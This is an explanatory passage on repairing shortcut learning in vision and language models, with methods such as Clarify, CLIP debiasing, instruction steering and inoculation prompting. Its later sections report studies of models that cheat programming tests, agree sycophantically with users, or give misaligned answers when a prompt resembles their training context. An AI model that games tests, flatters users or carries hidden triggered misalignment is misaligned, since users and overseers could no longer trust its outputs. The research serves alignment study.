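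Ahmed and colleagues supplied conflicting examples by pairing each of 3,000 training questions with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one from another subject area. The correct response to the last three was to decline. This training, combined with an earlier stage that contrasted right and wrong images, reduced the rate of mirages on blank or wrong images from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%, depending on the model. The remaining mirages were mostly on wrong images of the same kind. The models also declined some questions that came with the right image. One model declined 3.5% to 25.0% of these, depending on the random seed used in training.

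The timing of such feedback may matter. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026), a penalty for ignoring the video worked much better when applied before the shortcut formed than after.

### When the wording is legitimate evidence

Most bananas are yellow, and a model that didn't use this fact would do worse on blurry photographs. A *prior* is what one believes before seeing the evidence, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. If 90% of bananas are yellow and the rest are green, the prior odds are 9 to 1 for yellow. Suppose a green banana is twice as likely as a yellow one to produce a particular blurry photograph. The odds are then 9 to 2, and "yellow" is still the best answer. If a green banana is 50 times as likely to produce a particular clear photograph, the odds are 9 to 50 and the answer should be "green".

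Shin and colleagues accept this objection in principle. By their test, a prior that a model has learned is legitimate if the regularity holds where people will use the model and the visual evidence still affects the decision. The color of bananas meets the first condition almost anywhere, but a habit of ruling out the options that researchers added to a test fails it when somebody else writes the options.

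Researchers can test the second condition by keeping the question and options fixed and changing the image so that the right answer changes. If the new image is clear enough, a model that combines its prior with the image will change its answer, while one that uses its prior instead of the image won't. Testing only on ordinary images can't distinguish the two, because the prior is usually right.

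A model that receives no image can still say that bananas are usually yellow, as long as it also says that the image is missing. Its general knowledge about bananas justifies guessing the color, but not describing a picture it hasn't received.

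## Correction in words: telling a model which feature to use

Most of the repairs described so far change a model's examples, rewards or weights. If a developer can describe the shortcut, writing that description would take much less work. But some procedure still has to connect the description to what the model learns, and researchers have tried several.

### Spanish code and English prose

In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to sort passages into two categories. Every passage in the first category was in Spanish and contained code, and every passage in the second was English prose. The model could therefore sort this data perfectly by either language or the presence of code. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

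The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features, including capital letters, hedging, sycophancy and lying. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were usable. They trained each pair both ways round, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. Language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the right features.

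The result of a contest is the average log-odds with which the model follows feature A instead of feature B on the conflicting passages. The team gave every feature a strength s, chosen so that

s_A − s_B ≈ average log-odds in favor of A

The strength scores work like chess players' Elo ratings. If language had a strength of 6 and code a strength of 2, the model would follow language at odds of about 55 to 1 (e⁴). To test the scores, the team calculated them without one pair and then predicted that pair's winner. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with linear probes, which read the model's activations but leave the model unchanged.

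Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. This matters for developers who train classifiers to detect such behavior, because if every sycophantic reply in the training set goes to a user seeking validation, the classifier may learn to recognize those users and miss sycophancy toward anyone else. In a model with 27 billion parameters, lying and sycophancy stayed fairly weak, though harmful advice became stronger relative to other features.

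A single score per feature doesn't fully explain which feature a model learns. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was swapped. The team could not find out what determines such reversals.

### What naming the feature changes

The researchers then told the model which feature to use. One instruction was to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and ignore everything else. The researchers compared the results with those from a neutral instruction of the same form.

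Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned models toward it in the large majority of cases. It usually helped even when the named feature had been losing, which is when a developer would need it. But a model can move toward a feature without following it, because a small shift can't reverse a large gap in strength. Naming some of the strongest features even moved models away from them, perhaps because those features had little room to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for difficult features such as lying.

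The probes barely moved, even though the model had read the instruction before the passage. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose feature A shifts the model's average activations by a vector a, and feature B shifts them by b. A probe trained on passages where the two always agree points along a + b. On a passage that has A but not B, its score relative to the midpoint is

(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (|a|² − |b|²)/2

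The probe's score therefore favors whichever feature shifts the activations more. If language shifts them by 3 units and code by 2, the score is 2.5 in favor of language. An instruction can change the score only by changing these shifts, but the activations on the passage barely changed.

The team concluded that naming a feature changes the model's answer but not how it represents the passage. The evidence supports this well for the averaged activations of the original model, but it doesn't show what fine-tuning with the instruction changes inside the model.

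People chose the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right, and worried most about how the passages had been generated.

### Turning a phrase into a correction

An earlier system, *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), used people's words to sort the training data. Its web interface, built for people with no expertise in machine learning, shows images from one class at a time, with those the classifier got right on the left and those it got wrong on the right. The user compares the two sides and completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

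The system then uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into vectors e_i and e_t, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim = e_i·e_t / (|e_i| |e_t|)

Pictures above a chosen threshold are treated as containing what the phrase describes. The interface shows the split and a score from 0 to 1 for how well it separates errors from correct answers, so the user can try other words. Once the user settles on a phrase, the system splits the training pictures of that class in the same way. It then refits the classifier's last layer to lower the loss on whichever part currently has the higher loss. This is Group DRO with CLIP's predictions in place of group labels.

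Lee and colleagues asked 26 people to use the system on Waterbirds and CelebA, which took them an average of 2.7 minutes per data set. The table gives worst-group accuracy for classifiers that all use the same version of CLIP to extract features.

| Method | Information beyond class labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | none | 48.6% | 65.8% |
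| Clarify, average participant | a phrase | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | a phrase | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | group labels | 78.7% | 90.6% |
| Group DRO | group labels | 81.3% | 89.2% |

On CelebA, an average participant's phrase achieved most of the improvement that group labels did. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 6.4 percentage points over ordinary training, and average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because participants wrote several phrases and the researchers counted the one that led to each person's highest worst-group accuracy. Someone without group labels couldn't make that choice and would have to rely on the interface's own score.

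The phrases varied widely. For Waterbirds, many people wrote "forest", "trees" or "water", but others wrote "bird" or "eyes". Some participants noticed only large objects, and some described the class instead of the shortcut. But participants working on CelebA found errors the researchers had not known about, on people with "dirty blonde" or bleached hair.

The researchers also used the interface themselves on ImageNet and found 31 groups of pictures that a standard classifier often got wrong. For instance, it recognized sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining with their phrases required no new pictures and raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7%, while lowering overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The classifier still got most of the pictures in these groups wrong.

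### When the image-text model misreads the phrase

Clarify can correct only what CLIP recognizes. Suppose a user writes "forest" for the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set, 56 of which are on land. If CLIP finds 80% of those 56 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 1,057, the group it labels "forest" contains about 45 waterbirds on land and 106 on water. The classifier already does well on most of the 106, so the group's average loss is much lower than the loss on the 45 on land.

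A user can sometimes fix this by rewording, for example by trying "crimson" where "red" failed. That won't help when CLIP represents the subject poorly. Lee and colleagues give medical images as an example, so a radiologist might describe a shortcut precisely and still get a poor split. They also note that some failures are hard to put into a short phrase.

Adding the background to CLIP's written descriptions is even less reliable. CLIP, like ALIGN and AltCLIP, can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a written description of each class. Lee and colleagues collected worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for descriptions of the class alone and for descriptions of each group, which combine the class with the background.

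| Model | Descriptions of the class | Descriptions of the group |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | 36.6% | 55.9% |
| CLIP, larger version | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 29.4% |

Mentioning the background helped one model and harmed three. On CelebA, the group descriptions lowered worst-group accuracy for all four.

### Correcting an image classifier with text alone

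Because CLIP places text and pictures in the same space, developers can also correct an image classifier without using any pictures. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, removed unwanted directions from CLIP's text vectors. In the simplest version, v is a vector of length 1 that points from descriptions of land to descriptions of water, and w is the vector for "waterbird". The corrected vector is

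w′ = w − (w·v)v

CLIP scores a picture x by its dot product with w. After the correction, the part of x along v contributes nothing to the score, so changing only the text side can be enough. Chuang and colleagues use a more carefully calibrated projection and report less social bias and less reliance on spurious correlations, with no extra data or training. But if the direction for "water" overlaps with the one for "waterbird", removing the "water" direction also removes some of the intended feature.

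*Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) used a language model to write a balanced text data set, then used that text to adjust the prompts CLIP uses for classification. In a balanced set, descriptions of waterbirds in forests would be as common as descriptions of waterbirds on lakes, even if photographs of waterbirds in forests are rare. A model trained only on text can overfit to text, so the method also trains it to predict the unwanted attribute. The method performed about as well as methods that use labeled pictures.

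*TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2025) presents a text-based version of last-layer retraining, according to the references in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). Sentences are an attractive substitute for pictures because a language model can write any combination of features on request. But someone still has to know which combinations to ask for, and the result depends on how closely CLIP's vectors for sentences match its vectors for pictures.

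### Instructions to focus on a feature or ignore it

Language models accept instructions, so a user might tell one to ignore a shortcut. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, trained models to follow such instructions. Some training examples include an instruction to focus on one feature, ignore another, or do both, while others include no such instruction. The correct answer depends on the instruction.

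One test used the sentence pairs from MultiNLI, which come from different genres of text. The researchers assigned each genre one of the three labels, entailment, contradiction or neutral. Suppose they assigned "contradiction" to travel writing, and a pair from a travel guide is actually an entailment. The target answers would be:

| Instruction | Target answer |
|---|---|
| None | Entailment |
| Focus on the relation between the sentences | Entailment |
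| Ignore the genre | Entailment |
| Focus on the genre | Contradiction |

The team trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested them on data where the link between genre and label varied in strength, including one test where each genre was linked to a different label than in training. The models followed the instructions with high accuracy. On genres missing from training, they were still over 80% accurate when told to ignore the genre or focus on the sentences. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

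These results depended on the training data as well as the instruction. In the training data for this test, a pair's genre matched its true label only a third of the time, as it would by chance, so about two-thirds of the examples were conflicting, compared with 5% in Waterbirds. The method also needs a genre label for every example, which MultiNLI provides but many data sets lack. The experiment shows that a model can learn to turn a named feature on and off, but not that an instruction can undo a correlation that holds across most of the training data.

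The comparison with ordinary training was also uneven. In the main comparison, the other models received the same examples and target answers but not the instructions, so nothing in their input explained why the travel pair was sometimes an entailment and sometimes a contradiction.

A second test used BBQ, a set of questions that models may answer by relying on social stereotypes. Lamb and colleagues did not enforce the same balance in this test. They trained models on six kinds of bias, such as gender, and tested them on three others. The models followed instructions on the new kinds about as well as on the familiar ones. This is better evidence that one round of training can prepare a model for shortcuts that users name later, though all nine kinds involved social stereotypes.

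### Naming the unwanted cue during training

In *inoculation prompting*, developers reverse the usual instruction by telling the model to use the shortcut during training, then leave that instruction out afterward. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by having Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4.

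Each review came with tags for the topics it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. The team selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance all had ratings of 3 or 4 and the rest had ratings of 0, 1 or 2. They reversed this correlation in the test reviews. If the reversal is complete, a model that always predicts a rating in the range the tag suggests gets every test review wrong.

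No training review conflicted with the shortcut, so giving rare groups more weight could not have helped. The team instead added a sentence to every training prompt, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews," and left it out when they tested the model.

The best of six such sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Specific descriptions of which reviews to rate higher worked better than vague ones. Sentences that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from having different prompts in training and testing. The method also worked when food was the shortcut and the reviews had no tags.

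Instructing the model only at test time was much less effective. When the researchers added the sentence "All reviews have a sentiment of 0-4 inclusive, regardless of category" after ordinary training, it made only a small difference.

### Why asking for the shortcut can weaken it

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, suggests an explanation. If the instruction already makes the unwanted behavior likely, the training examples are less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent.

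The loss from the Waterbirds example gives a rough estimate of this effect if we treat each review as a choice between the high and low ranges of ratings. If the model starts with a margin of 1 for the correct range, the example's update to the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If the instruction raises the margin to 4, this factor falls to 0.018, about a fifteenth of its earlier value. Training then does little to make the model connect ambiance with high ratings by itself. The model still has to use the review to choose between 3 and 4, because the instruction doesn't specify which is correct.

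On this account, instructions that produce more of the unwanted behavior before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between these two effects on the restaurant reviews and of 0.57 to 0.69 in three other tests. An exception was a basic version of Qwen 2 trained on programs that passed a given test by cheating. None of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet adding them during training still reduced cheating afterward. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instructions early in training.

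The effect of wording can be hard to predict. In another experiment, the training data taught a model to agree with users about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct made it less likely to confirm wrong answers. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt this test to prevent shortcuts and found that the method rarely led the model to reject the false answer and give the right one.

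### Is it the meaning or just the change of prompt?

A model might learn to do everything in the training set only when a certain sentence is present. Removing the sentence would then suppress both good and bad behavior. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for this effect in seven setups from the two earlier papers.

In one setup, researchers trained a model on playful answers in French, wanting it to learn the French but not the playfulness. When they used one fixed instruction to be playful during training, the model later used less French and was less playful. Using thousands of rewordings of the instruction instead restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. But in most other setups, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted behavior.

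Irrelevant prompts sometimes had a similar effect. When the team trained a model on bad medical advice, giving it the persona of a chess player partly reduced its harmful behavior on unrelated questions. But with the Spanish answers in capitals, irrelevant prompts made both habits carry over more strongly. Riché and Warncke conclude that the change of prompt explains part of the benefit in at least some cases, but they can't say how much. Each of their data points comes from a single training run, and they didn't test the restaurant reviews, where naming the wrong cue did much worse than naming the right one.

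*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also supports the view that an instruction's meaning matters. In tests on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, instructions naming the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo instructions did. Strong instructions lowered the rate of misaligned answers from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

### When the phrase comes back

Inoculation can leave the shortcut in the model, connected to the instruction that named it. After the restaurant-review training, Wichers and colleagues asked the inoculated model to rate ambiance reviews higher. It was then less accurate on the reversed test than a model trained without the instruction, which suggests it relied more heavily on the cue.

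A prompt can bring out misaligned behavior without repeating the exact phrase used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The models appeared aligned in standard tests. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that such requests prevent broad misalignment because the examples fit the persona of an educator, so training moves the model toward that persona instead of a malicious one. But when given an educational prompt similar to the training context, the GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o models trained on the same kind of data did so only 0.3% of the time, so the effect depends on the model.

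*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) labeled the unwanted behavior with an invented word that no user would type by accident. Three test prompts that didn't contain the word still all increased misaligned behavior. English synonyms for the word often had the same effect, as did an instruction that negated it, though results varied widely between training runs.

One possible repair is further training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) puts the inoculation phrase back into the prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the phrase. Developers again need to know the phrase. The method targets the trigger directly, but they would have to test other wordings to find out whether the behavior is gone or just harder to trigger.

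### One sentence or a few hundred labels

Writing a sentence takes far less time than collecting labels. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which people needed 4.4 minutes to label 100 handwritten digits carefully. At that speed, someone could label about 61 pictures in the 2.7 minutes that a Clarify user spent on a data set. Last-layer retraining used 133 waterbirds on land. To find that many in ordinary data, a developer would have to check the backgrounds of about 2,600 waterbirds, which would take nearly two hours at the same speed.

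A user can describe a shortcut only after seeing the errors it causes. A random sample of 500 pictures from the Waterbirds training distribution would contain about six waterbirds on land. A classifier with 63.4% accuracy on that group would get about two of them wrong, and few people would recognize a pattern in two pictures. The standard validation set has an unusually high proportion of these birds, which makes the pattern easier to see. Methods that don't require the user to name the shortcut, such as tie training and GRASP, avoid this difficulty, though they have other requirements.

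Labeled examples have limits too. In the feature-strength study, the researchers also trained on one kind of conflicting passage, such as Spanish prose labeled as prose, and tested on the other kind, English code. The model then used the weaker, intended feature in 69% of pairs. The training failed consistently when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7, or odds of more than 300,000 to 1. Most failures involved behaviors such as lying. When the researchers mixed in conflicting examples of both kinds, the effect depended on the number of those examples, not their share of the data. A developer with a large data set may therefore need no more of them than one with a small data set.

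Even a correction made entirely in words needs labeled conflicting examples to show that it worked. Separating a worst-group accuracy of 63.4% from one of 69.8% by two standard errors takes about 430 waterbirds on land if each classifier is tested on its own sample, and fewer if both are tested on the same pictures. Finding that many by random search would mean checking about 8,500 waterbirds. CLIP can shorten the search by using the user's phrase to flag pictures. If it sorts them as accurately as in the "forest" example, 30% of those it flags are waterbirds on land, and a person would need to check only about 1,400. However, the test would then leave out the waterbirds on land that CLIP fails to recognize. The corrected classifier may do worst on those, because CLIP also sorted its training data.
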